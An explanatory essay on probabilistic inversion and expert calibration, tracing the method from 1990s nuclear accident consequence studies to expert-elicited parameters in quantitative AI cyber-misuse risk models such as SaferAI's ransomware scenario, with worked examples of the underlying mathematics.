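# Probability inversion and AI-risk models: do judgements about observable quantities give calibrated parameters?

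## What experts are asked, and what calibration means

Probabilistic inversion, also called probability inversion, is a method for estimating model parameters that nobody can measure. Analysts ask experts about quantities that are measurable, at least in principle, then look for a probability distribution over the parameters under which the model's predictions match the experts' answers. Mathematicians and engineers worked the method out in the 1990s for studies of nuclear accidents. It looks attractive for AI as well, because people who model AI risks have little historical data and turn to experts for many of their inputs, a practice that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes.

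### Models, parameters and quantiles

A quantitative risk model is a set of equations, usually written as a computer program, for estimating how likely some harm is and how large it would be. COSYMA, a European program for reactor accidents, is a typical example. The user specifies a release of radioactive material, and the program computes how the material spreads through air, soil and food, what doses people receive, and how many of them fall ill or die. The equations also need values that the user has to supply, called parameters, such as how quickly particles settle on grass or how steeply cancer risk rises with dose. COSYMA has many hundreds of parameters, according to *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty Assessment Using COSYMA* (Jones, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2001).

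Cooke and Goossens (1999) point out in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that, unless a model is linear, entering a best guess for each parameter does not reliably give a best guess of the result. They recommend an uncertainty analysis instead. The analyst assigns a joint probability distribution to the parameters, draws a value for each, runs the model and stores the result, then repeats this until the stored results form a distribution. The parameter distribution must be joint, meaning that it gives probabilities to combinations of values, because some parameters tend to be high or low together.

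Analysts take the distribution from measurements where good ones exist, and otherwise ask experts. Few people could draw a whole probability curve for an unknown quantity, so analysts usually ask for three quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the unknown quantity falls with a stated probability. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5% quantile, a 50% chance that it is below the 50% quantile, or median, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95% quantile. The range between the 5% and 95% quantiles is the expert's 90% interval.

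For example, one panel in the 1990s nuclear study estimated how many people would eventually die of cancer caused by a high dose of radiation. Cooke and Goossens report the panel's combined answer as a median of 10.2 deaths per 100 people each receiving one gray (a unit of absorbed dose), with a 90% interval from 3.5 to 28.5. Four other sources had published single estimates of the same risk, ranging from about 5 to about 12. Anyone who took that range as the uncertainty would have thought the matter far more settled than the panel did. Cooke and Goossens warn against this because a spread of best estimates measures how much people disagree, and people can agree closely about something none of them knows well.

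### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities given to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for 100 unknown quantities and somebody later measures all 100. If the expert is calibrated, about 90 of the intervals will contain the measured value. If only 60 do, the intervals were too narrow and the expert was overconfident. If all 100 do, the intervals were probably too wide.

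Three quantiles allow a finer count because they divide the possible values into four ranges. Of the 100 measured values, about 5 should fall below the expert's 5% quantile, 45 between that and the median, 45 between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5 above that. An expert whose intervals miss ten values, all above the 95% quantile, passes the simple count but tends to guess low.

Even a well-calibrated expert will miss somewhat more or less often than expected, particularly when the questions are few. In an example from Cooke and Goossens, an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 quantities. The expected number of misses is two, but they would not worry about three or four, though they would about ten. If the questions are unrelated to one another, a perfectly calibrated expert misses four or more of the 20 about 13% of the time, and ten or more less than once in 100,000 attempts. Calibration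 is therefore a property of a series of answers. A single miss is weak evidence that an expert is poorly calibrated, and a single hit is even weaker evidence that they are well calibrated.

A badly calibrated expert may still know the subject. Cooke and Goossens attributed much of the poor performance they saw to unfamiliarity with expressing uncertainty as probabilities, which a scientific education mostly does not teach. The word "calibration" can also mislead, because modellers use it to mean tuning a model's parameters to fit data. A model tuned in that way can still produce 90% intervals that miss half the time.

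Informativeness is separate from calibration and refers to how narrow the expert's distribution is. An expert can be calibrated but uninformative, for instance by answering every question about tomorrow's temperature with the range that covers 90% of all days on record. The nuclear study produced some similarly uninformative intervals. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) reports that the top and bottom quantiles of the experts' combined distribution for resuspension, the process that returns deposited material to the air, differed by a factor of more than 10,000. An interval that wide is likely to contain the true value but is not much help to someone planning an evacuation.

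Experts' distributions can also be informative but poorly calibrated. Cooke and Goossens describe a reanalysis of six years of Dutch weather forecasts, in which forecasters gave probability distributions for rain, visibility and wind speed over five successive six-hour periods. The distributions were only slightly less informative for the later periods, but calibration was much worse after the first 12 hours. The forecasters knew less about the later weather and apparently did not widen their ranges enough to reflect that. A narrow distribution is better than a wide one only if the calibration is sound, which has to be checked by comparing the answers with measurements. Analysts usually do this by asking extra questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn.

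### Quantities that somebody could measure

The method's central rule is to ask experts only about physical quantities that an experiment could, hypothetically, measure. It came from work on COSYMA and its American counterpart, MACCS. Both programs were complete by 1990, and in 1991 the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a joint study of how uncertain the programs' predictions were. In earlier studies of this kind, the programs' developers had mostly chosen the distributions themselves. The joint study instead recruited 68 specialists for eight panels, on subjects from the movement of plumes to late cancers, and drew up 1,920 questions for them. But many of the programs' inputs were what Goossens and colleagues call mathematical constructs: numbers that come from fitting a particular curve to data and have no physical meaning without it. A specialist who preferred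 a different curve would have had no opinion about them. The organisers therefore asked only about measurable quantities, so the experts did not have to know the programs or accept the models inside them, and could use any models they liked.

Kraan's (2002) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, defines the terms. A quantity is observable if there is a physical procedure, even an impractical one, for determining its value. An elicitation variable is a quantity about which the experts state their uncertainty, and under the Delft rule it must be observable. A target variable is an uncertain model parameter for which the analyst wants a distribution.

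The proviso about practicality matters because nobody would need to convene a panel if a cheap experiment could settle the question. Cooke and Goossens compare the questions to thought experiments in physics, out of reach for reasons of money, morality, time or distance. One question in the joint study concerned the number of leukaemia deaths 40 years after a population received one gray of radiation within a minute. Nobody will run that experiment, but it is clear what it would involve, and a count of deaths would give the answer.

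Some target variables are observable and need no inversion. The speed at which particles settle on a surface is a parameter in the accident programs, and experimenters also measure it, so the analysts could ask about it directly. The soil model's parameters, by contrast, cannot be measured directly. The model treats the ground as five stacked boxes, and a transfer coefficient gives the share of material that passes from one box to the next in a short interval, but real soil has no boxes. The analysts therefore asked how long it would take for half of the material starting in the top layer to move below a given depth. Those times were the elicitation variables, and the coefficients were the target variables. The plume model has an even clearer example of a parameter that cannot be measured directly, since the physical unit of one coefficient changes with the value of another.

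Risk models contain many probabilities, which need special handling. Cooke and Goossens hold that a probability is not directly observable, whether it means a degree of belief or a frequency in the very long run. Asking experts how uncertain they are about the probability that a pump fails invites confusion about which meaning is intended. Cooke and Goossens instead ask how many out of 1,000,000 motor-driven pumps of a given power rating would fail before 1,000 hours of continuous service. They then use the answer divided by a million as the probability.

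The conditions of the imagined experiment need the same care. One question fixed the cloud cover, and an expert might well object that high and low clouds let through very different amounts of sunlight. The analyst should reply that the clouds' height is unknown and that the expert's range has to be wide enough to allow for it. If two experts assume different cloud heights without saying so, they are answering different questions, and the analyst would learn little about calibration by comparing either answer with one measurement.

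Even this broad definition excludes some parameters. Jones and colleagues did not ask experts at what dose the authorities would order an evacuation, because that depends on what a particular emergency team would choose to do. They judged that existing expert elicitation methods could not quantify that kind of uncertainty.

For the remaining parameters, the preference for observable quantities has spread well beyond nuclear safety. *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) reports a consensus among statisticians in its favour. Kraan and Bedford (2005), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert judgments in the quantification of model uncertainty*, go further and hold that experts can be expected to assess only observable quantities, never abstract parameters. Somebody must then translate the experts' answers back into parameters. Cooke and Kraan (2000),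 in *Processing Expert Judgements in Accident Consequence Modelling*, count 33 models for which the joint study did this. In a later interview, *Building on Foundations* (2021), Roger Cooke, the Delft mathematician behind much of the work, named the nuclear studies as the most influential in developing probabilistic inversion.

### When a parameter has no true value to check

A calibration check counts how many intervals contain the measured value. A transfer coefficient between two imaginary boxes can never be measured, so if an analyst publishes a 90% interval for it, no procedure could show that the interval missed. Taken literally, the question of whether such a parameter's distribution is calibrated has no answer.

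The analyst can instead test the parameter distribution against measurable quantities. This involves running the model with parameter values drawn from the distribution, obtaining 90% intervals for those quantities, and counting how many intervals contain the true value. For the soil model, the quantities might be caesium concentrations at various depths in fields that have been sampled. If about 90% of the intervals contain the true value, there is some reason to trust the distribution for predictions of that sort. But this may be only weak evidence that the distribution is right about the parameters themselves. *elicito* (2025), a paper on software for eliciting expert knowledge, notes that information about outcomes is easy for experts to interpret but often constrains the underlying parameters only weakly.

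A different check, which is much easier and can be mistaken for this one, is to run the parameter distributions forward through the model and compare the results with the experts' answers. Harper, in *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, reports that the joint study's team did this for rain-driven deposition and closely recovered the experts' combined answers. That is good evidence that the translation worked, but the match would have been just as close if the experts had been overconfident, because the distributions would have reproduced their overconfidence.

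Whether judgements about observable quantities give calibrated parameters depends on three things: whether the experts' answers are calibrated, whether the inversion reproduces those answers, and whether the resulting parameters give good predictions about quantities the experts were not asked about. Only a comparison with measured values can settle the first, and for the questions that matter most, those measurements usually do not exist yet. The second and third determine whether the inversion preserves whatever calibration the answers had.

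The model may not hold where people use it. Experts may correctly estimate how fast caesium sinks in one kind of soil over ten years, and the inversion may match their estimates perfectly, but the equations could still be wrong for another soil or over a century. Jones and colleagues thought that the parameters reflect some of the doubt about the equations, because the experts are free to reason with their own models. In 2001, they also wrote that no formal technique existed for quantifying the effects of the remaining doubt.

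## The numbers that AI-risk models need from experts

The programs in the nuclear study were complete before anyone recruited an expert, so the analysts knew which parameters needed distributions. People who model AI risks are still choosing their equations, and that choice determines what they have to ask experts. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, provides a detailed example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

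### From a scenario to an annual loss

The analysts first chose nine scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack method, which they drew from existing lists. Most of the nine were attacks with historical precedents in which AI seemed likely to help. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In the scenario the human experts worked on, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

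The second step is to turn the scenario into a model with four kinds of factor: the number of actors who attempt the attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step of an attempt, and the damage from each successful attack. The expected loss is their product:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

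The analysts take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between machines. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step in the model succeeds, so the probability of success is the product of the step probabilities. Finer steps are easier to think about, but they may not make the answers better.

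In the third step, the analysts estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. This baseline is the reference point for uplift, the change in an attacker's success, speed or numbers that is due to access to an AI system. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues settled on these values:

| Factor | 5% quantile | Most likely value | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
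| Criminal groups making this attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and victims who do not | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The most likely values for the step probabilities range from 50%, for getting malicious code to run, to 100%, for finding a vulnerable target. The product of all the step probabilities is 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed 128 times a year, at about $800,000 each time, or roughly $102 million in total.

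The authors had little data behind their figure of ten groups. They assumed that there were 700 affiliates, the groups or individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from a larger operator, and that 200 of these were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 targeted companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. This gives about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Other fractions they considered plausible gave between one and 40 groups.

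The number of attempts was even harder to estimate, because criminals do not publish their failures. The paper estimates 150 a year from the working hours of a ten-person group, 350 from reported successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated, and it uses 200. The figure of 350 assumes about 35 successes per group and a success rate of 10%. At the model's own rate of 6.4%, 35 successes would take nearly 550 attempts, and 200 attempts would produce only about 13 successes. The baseline therefore does not reproduce the paper's own estimate of successful attacks, even though these are the easiest of these quantities to count, since ransomware operators list their victims online.

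### What the experts have to estimate

The fourth step is to link the factors to something measurable about an AI system. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. The cyber study used two. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, each with a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The study took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and matched every factor to one of the two benchmarks.

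Some of the matches are loose. For instance, neither benchmark tests negotiation, but the authors needed an indicator for the chance that a victim pays. They chose Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files, which might affect the negotiation.

The fifth step is expert elicitation. The expert imagines a language model that solves a particular benchmark task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates what a factor's value would be if the attackers had full access to that model. One such factor is the probability that a criminal group would succeed in developing a certain type of malware. The experts are free to infer what else the model could do.

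For every combination of factor and task, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then states their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. The format comes from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again without having to agree. In the nuclear study, all the experts gave values for the same three quantiles. Here one expert may give a 60% interval and another a 95% interval, so anyone checking calibration would have to compare each interval with its own stated confidence. The best guess is treated as the most likely value, which can differ noticeably from the median if the distribution is skewed.

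The workload for experts is considerable. The ransomware model needed estimates of ten factors: six probabilities, the number of groups, the number of attempts, the ransom and the recovery cost. Each expert had to estimate every factor for five tasks, giving 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so an expert had to provide 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons, and there were two rounds. The modellers had already left out every probability with a baseline of at least 85%, reasoning that AI could not raise it much.

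Most of these questions concern observable quantities in the Delft sense. One can imagine giving the AI model to a thousand criminal groups and counting how many succeed, though nobody would do it. Cooke and Goossens would have preferred to ask for that count rather than a probability, but rewording the question would be easy.

The imaginary model is a bigger problem, because real AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The authors ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and the best agent they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place it on the scale, they added up those ranks, which gave 113, and treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. The experts had estimated the effect of a system that solves everything up to some point and almost nothing beyond it, but the authors applied those estimates to an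 agent that had failed most of the easy tasks and solved three of the harder ones. Even a perfect experiment with the real agent would not show whether the experts' estimates for the imaginary model were correct.

In the sixth step, the analysts fit a distribution to each answer. They then simulate the annual loss using the procedure Cooke and Goossens recommend, except that each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps some related answers together. For example, if one expert thinks AI helps attackers everywhere and another thinks it hardly helps at all, no run combines the first expert's number of groups with the second expert's success rates.

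### How far the experts agreed

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers call this a convenience sample, meaning that the experts were available and willing rather than selected to be representative. Between the two rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by forecasters with strong track records.

The experts disagreed much more about counts and damages than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, disagreement about counts and damages grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The authors point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If an attacker already gets into the network 60% of the time, that rate can increase by a factor of at most 1.7, whereas the number of criminal groups could grow tenfold.

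The experts' reasons suggest that arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because the main obstacle to becoming an affiliate is being accepted by a ransomware operator. LockBit, once the most active operator, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work independently with old ransomware code. The experts broadly accepted that AI could save a group a lot of technical work, but they were unsure whether the group would use the time saved for more attacks, which might attract the police. These disagreements are about criminals' motives and organisation, on which a hacking benchmark provides little information.

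The authors also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges in this way and others hardly did. The authors acknowledge that this does not test calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

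Two experts gave irregular answers. One estimated a factor with AI assistance at only a third of the baseline without it, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to a factor, whether the AI could solve the easiest or the hardest. That could be a considered opinion, since an expert may believe that hacking ability doesn't affect, say, the size of a ransom. The first answer is harder to defend. It could simply be a slip, since the expert had 50 estimates to make, but an error that large matters in a panel of nine.

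An earlier pilot study asked far less of its experts and still had problems. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covered only the creation and deployment of malware, one step in a scenario in which criminals attack a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's baseline probability of success at this step at 25%. The experts estimated how that probability would change if the group could use a language model able to solve a given Cybench task but nothing harder. They did this for five tasks, with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and had 15 minutes for each: seven and a half to read the material and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

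Twenty experts were invited and eleven accepted, but two of those could not attend and two left after an hour. Of the seven who finished, two were excluded because they had misunderstood the question. The answers from the other five put the probability of success at 30–35% with the language models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The width of that second range is mostly due to a split between the two discussion groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder tasks would help them a great deal. The other thought that competition exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while developing malware involves many messy problems at once. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of the first group gave final answers of 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two in the second group both gave 33%.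 The average is 48%, a figure that none of the five gave. Discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. Because the members of each group influenced one another, their five answers provide less information than five independent answers would.

The authors conclude that the main uncertainty may be about which tests matter in the real world, rather than what AI systems can do on tests. They argue that more competition exercises would not help, and recommend uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI. That seems right for this disagreement. Both groups accepted the premise that the model could solve the task, so a more precise score would not have changed their views.

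### Agreeing on terms and structure

The experts in the pilot wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the language model could solve the task consistently or had done it once. Several had already answered under different assumptions about these points. No method of combining or inverting their answers can correct for that.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project faced this problem on a larger scale. It aimed to map the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and how they depend on one another. Before asking for numbers, its members tried to establish whether experts meant the same thing by the project's terms. This was sensible, because two experts might each give a 30% chance of humans "losing control" of an AI system while one is thinking of a company that cannot shut down a program for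 a day and the other of a permanent loss of human authority. An analyst who saw only the numbers would wrongly conclude that they agreed.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start with the decisions that the numbers are supposed to inform. They reviewed the thresholds at which AI companies say that a model would pose a serious cyber risk. Amazon's threshold, for example, is a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. They found that many thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence. They want quantitative thresholds that take uncertainty into account, and they propose using Bayesian networks to develop them.

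A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows running from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. Each quantity has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the quantities that point to it. An analyst who gets new evidence about one part of the network can use the rules of probability to update the rest. Jackson and colleagues want to use several kinds of evidence, including benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm), and to keep updating the results. They illustrate the idea with phishing, breaking a general worry about AI-written messages into measurable variables.

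SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but much sparser. Their experts estimate each step's probability given only the benchmark task and success at the previous step. Multiplying these probabilities is valid as long as a step can be reached only if all the earlier ones succeeded. SaferAI accepts that the resulting network is suitable for calculating the overall chance of success but not for answering arbitrary questions about how the steps are related.

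A richer network needs more numbers. If a yes-or-no event depends on five other yes-or-no events, those five have 32 possible combinations, and the analyst needs a probability for each. A common shortcut is to assume a formula such as the noisy OR, in which each of the five causes has its own chance of producing the event, independently of the others. The analyst then needs five probabilities instead of 32. A further "leak" probability usually covers causes that the analyst left out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which assumes that attackers can succeed only by the routes in the model.

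### Independence and the lack of outcomes

Other simplifications concern factors that probably move together. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model this connection. The average of the product of two uncertain factors equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is positive if the factors tend to be high together. Leaving out a positive covariance makes the expected loss too low.

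Suppose it is equally likely that AI helps attackers a little, with 10 groups succeeding in 5% of attempts, or a lot, with 30 groups succeeding in 15%. At 200 attempts per group, there would be either 100 or 900 successful attacks, for an average of 500. Multiplying the average number of groups, 20, by 200 attempts and the average success rate of 10% gives only 400. SaferAI draws all the values from one expert at a time, which avoids this error if the two possibilities are the views of two different experts. The error remains if a single expert is unsure which is right, because the program draws that expert's number of groups and success rate separately. Estimating the factors for a specified level of AI capability removes some of the shared uncertainty, but the experts in the pilot disagreed about what a given capability would mean in practice.

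The method also handles extreme losses poorly. Experts give their uncertainty about the average damage per attack, not the range of damage across attacks. The authors think the method probably understates total harm if a few disasters account for much of it, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

Comparing the predictions with what happens would reveal such errors, but no verifiable data connect a benchmark score with a change in any of the four factors. Uplift studies could supply some, but they cover only AI systems that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic trial in which a leading state's hackers attack a defence company. Firms that monitor cyberattacks might notice a large rise in ransomware, but AI systems would be improving meanwhile, so it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of capability. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions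 before uplift studies take place, which would at least prevent anyone from adjusting them afterwards.

In the meantime, researchers have tested parts of the process. In one experiment, they changed three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the model to an expert reviewer with a warning that some values might be false. They had raised the chance of getting malicious code to run from 50% to 85%. The reviewer thought this was a little high and suggested 60%. The reviewer also thought a second inflated value was too high, and disagreed with the reasoning behind a third, which the researchers had cut from 90% to 25%. This is some evidence that a reviewer can catch large mistakes. The experiment cannot show whether 50% or 60% is closer to the truth, and a model's total depends on many such differences.

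### Which parameters need inversion

Some of the parameters in these models could be measured now, some could be measured only in principle, and the rest cannot be measured because they exist only inside a model.

Benchmark scores, ransom payments and recovery costs can already be measured, but the available figures do not always agree. Two firms that track ransomware reported that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back. One suggested explanation is that the survey's respondents were describing their worst incidents. Experts can help to interpret such figures, but it is better to collect data with clear definitions. Collecting data is also the better way to estimate the uplift from an existing AI system on a task that volunteers can safely attempt.

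The number of criminal groups and the number of failed attempts are measurable only in principle, by an observer with access to every criminal's computer. The success rate of attackers who use a future AI system is also measurable in principle, if the question describes the system well enough. Analysts can ask experts about these quantities directly, preferably as counts, without using inversion. Inversion may still be useful where experts know a combination of factors better than the factors themselves. For example, if they have a fair idea of how many attacks succeed each year, the number of attempts times the success rate must be close to that number. Checking this would have exposed the mismatch in the ransomware baseline.

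Slopes, elasticities, correlations and the leak probability exist only inside a model. After their pilot, Murray and colleagues drew a curve through the experts' average answers to show how the probability of success rises with the first solve time of the hardest task that the AI can solve. The curve's steepness, like the fitted constants in the nuclear programs, has meaning only for the type of curve they chose. An elasticity gives the percentage change in one quantity, such as the number of criminal groups, for a 1% change in another, such as the profit from an attack. A single value makes sense only if the model assumes that this percentage is the same at every level of profit. The correlation between an analyst's uncertainty about the number of groups and about their success rate describes the analyst's beliefs, not the criminals. The leak probability depends on which routes the analyst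 left out of the model.

Inversion matters most for this last group because the values can't be measured and experts may be unable to estimate them directly. An expert on ransomware gangs, for example, may know a lot about how the gangs respond to money but have no opinion about an elasticity. Modellers therefore tend to fix such parameters by assumption. A modeller who leaves out a correlation or a leak probability is in effect estimating it at zero with no uncertainty, usually without special knowledge of the subject.

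The analyst could instead ask about quantities that depend on the parameter. Suppose an expert expects 10 groups to make a certain attack at today's profits and 14 if profits doubled. In a model with a constant elasticity, the elasticity would be log(1.4)/log(2), or about 0.49. In reality the expert would be uncertain about both numbers and would give a distribution for each. The analyst would then need a distribution for the elasticity and the model's other parameters that reproduces the expert's distributions.

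## How probabilistic inversion works

Suppose an expert thinks that a certain kind of ransomware attack is equally likely to attract 8 or 12 criminal groups today, and equally likely to attract 12 or 18 if profits doubled. To turn these answers into a distribution for the elasticity, the analyst has to know which number today goes with which number after profits double, and the expert has not said. If 8 groups would become 12 and 12 would become 18, the number grows by half either way and the elasticity is certainly 0.58. If 8 would become 18 and 12 would stay at 12, the elasticity is equally likely to be 1.17 or zero. If the two numbers are independent, the elasticity is zero, 0.58 or 1.17, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. All three distributions reproduce the expert's answers, so probabilistic inversion needs a rule for choosing among solutions as well as a way to find them.

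### The problem in words and symbols

Ordinary inversion is the task of finding an input for which a known function gives a known output. *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* (Neslo and Cooke, 2011) describes probabilistic inversion as the same task with random quantities in place of fixed numbers.

Write x for a combination of parameter values and T for the model, so that T(x) is the list of observable quantities that the model predicts from x. Let ν (nu) be the experts' distribution for those observables, and let μ (mu) be a distribution over the parameters. Drawing parameters from μ and running the model on each draw gives a distribution of outputs, which mathematicians call the push-forward of μ under T. For any set B of possible outputs, the push-forward probability of B is the total probability that μ gives to parameter combinations whose outputs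 lie in B. If T⁻¹(B) stands for the set of those combinations, the problem is to find a μ such that

μ(T⁻¹(B)) = ν(B) for every set B of outputs.

The symbol T⁻¹ denotes the set of all parameter combinations that give a particular output. There may be many of them, so the symbol does not mean that anyone can run the model backwards.

Kraan uses very small models to show what can go wrong. One has two parameters and predicts the difference between them. If the experts are certain that the difference is zero, any distribution in which the parameters are always equal is a solution. Both parameters could be exactly 3, or they could share a value anywhere between 0 and 1. The experts' certainty about the difference gives no information about how large the parameters are.

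Another of Kraan's models has a single parameter, x, and predicts two observables, x itself and the constant ½. Suppose the experts' joint distribution for the two observables is uniform over the unit square. The model's predictions all lie on one line across the square, and the experts give that line zero probability. No distribution over x can reproduce the experts' distribution, so the problem is infeasible.

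In a third example, the model has two parameters and its predictions are the parameters themselves. The experts are sure that the two values are equal, but think that any shared value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A solution exists, because the analyst can copy the experts' distribution. But an analyst who starts with a distribution spread evenly over the unit square cannot reach that solution by adjusting probabilities. The diagonal, where the two values are equal, starts with zero probability, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. For this reason Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, include a starting distribution, λ (lambda), in their definition of the problem and require μ to give zero probability to every set of parameter values to which λ gives zero.

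Analysts rarely have the whole of ν. Experts typically give three quantiles for each observable and may say nothing about how the observables vary together. The analyst then looks for a μ whose push-forward has those quantiles, which usually allows many more solutions than requiring it to equal ν. This happens in the elasticity example, where only one distribution for the elasticity would have been possible if the expert had also said how likely each pair of numbers was.

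### Choosing the solution closest to a starting distribution

The usual rule is to accept the solution that differs least from the starting distribution, which is often a broad one, such as a uniform distribution over a plausible range. Relative information, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference. If q and p are distributions over the same list of possibilities, the relative information of q with respect to p is

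I(q | p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose someone sees an outcome without knowing whether it came from q or p. Seeing outcome i changes the log odds in favour of q by log(qᵢ/pᵢ), and the relative information is the average change if the outcomes do come from q. A small value means that it would take many observations to tell the two distributions apart.

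Two dice show how the rule works. The parameters are the numbers on the dice, the model adds them, and the starting distribution gives each of the 36 combinations a probability of 1/36. An expert who has seen only the totals reports that the total is 7 half the time, and reports nothing else. One solution assigns that whole half to one combination, a 1 on the first die and a 6 on the second. Another divides it equally among the six combinations that total 7, giving each a probability of 1/12. Both solutions divide the other half equally among the remaining 30 combinations, giving each a probability of 1/60. The relative information is 1.19 for the first solution and 0.29 for the second, which is the lowest value any solution can have.

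Kraan proves that the same pattern holds in general. Let γ (gamma) be the push-forward of the starting distribution, which gives the predictions the model would make before anyone consulted an expert. For any solution μ,

I(μ | λ) = I(ν | γ) + the average over outputs y of I(μ_y | λ_y),

where μ_y and λ_y are the distributions over the parameter combinations that produce the output y. The term I(ν | γ) compares the experts' answers with the model's original predictions and is the same for every solution. The average is zero only if the solution keeps the original proportions among parameter combinations that give the same output. Exactly one solution does so, provided that the experts give no probability to outputs that were impossible under the starting distribution and that certain technical conditions hold. Its density is

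new density at x = starting density at x × (experts' density at T(x)) / (original predicted density at T(x)).

The original probability that the dice total 7 was 1/6 and the expert's is 1/2, so each combination that makes 7 becomes three times as likely. Every other combination becomes 0.6 times as likely.

In the formula, the experts' answers determine how much probability each output receives, and the analyst's starting distribution alone determines how that probability is divided among the parameter combinations that produce that output. For example, an expert's probabilities for the total of two dice, even if perfectly calibrated, give no reason to think that a 7 comes from a 1 and a 6 as often as from a 3 and a 4.

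Kraan and Bedford give two reasons for minimising relative information. Doing so picks out one solution where there would otherwise be many, and it makes the numerical algorithms stable by guaranteeing that they converge. These are good reasons to adopt it as a convention, but neither implies that the chosen solution is closer to the truth than the others.

### Re-weighting a sample

The formula for the new density needs the experts' complete distribution for the outputs, and analysts usually have only quantiles. The most general algorithms therefore work with a large sample of parameter values:

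1. Draw N combinations of parameter values from the starting distribution and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Run the model on each combination and record the observables that it predicts.
3. For each observable, sort the samples into the four intervals formed by the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
4. Change the weights until, for every observable, the samples in the four intervals have total weights of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

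The weighted sample is the new parameter distribution. The analyst draws parameter combinations from it with probabilities equal to their weights and uses them in further calculations. The method only runs the model forwards, so it works even when the analyst cannot see or rearrange the model's equations. Du and colleagues point out that a computer can process the samples one at a time, so there is almost no limit on their number.

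Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, illustrate the last step with a single requirement. They draw 10,000 pairs of numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the first number is larger in about half the pairs. They then require the first number to be larger with 80% probability. The roughly 5,000 pairs in which it is larger must share a total weight of 0.8, so the weight of each rises from 0.0001 to 0.00016. The other pairs share the remaining 0.2, so the weight of each falls to 0.00004.

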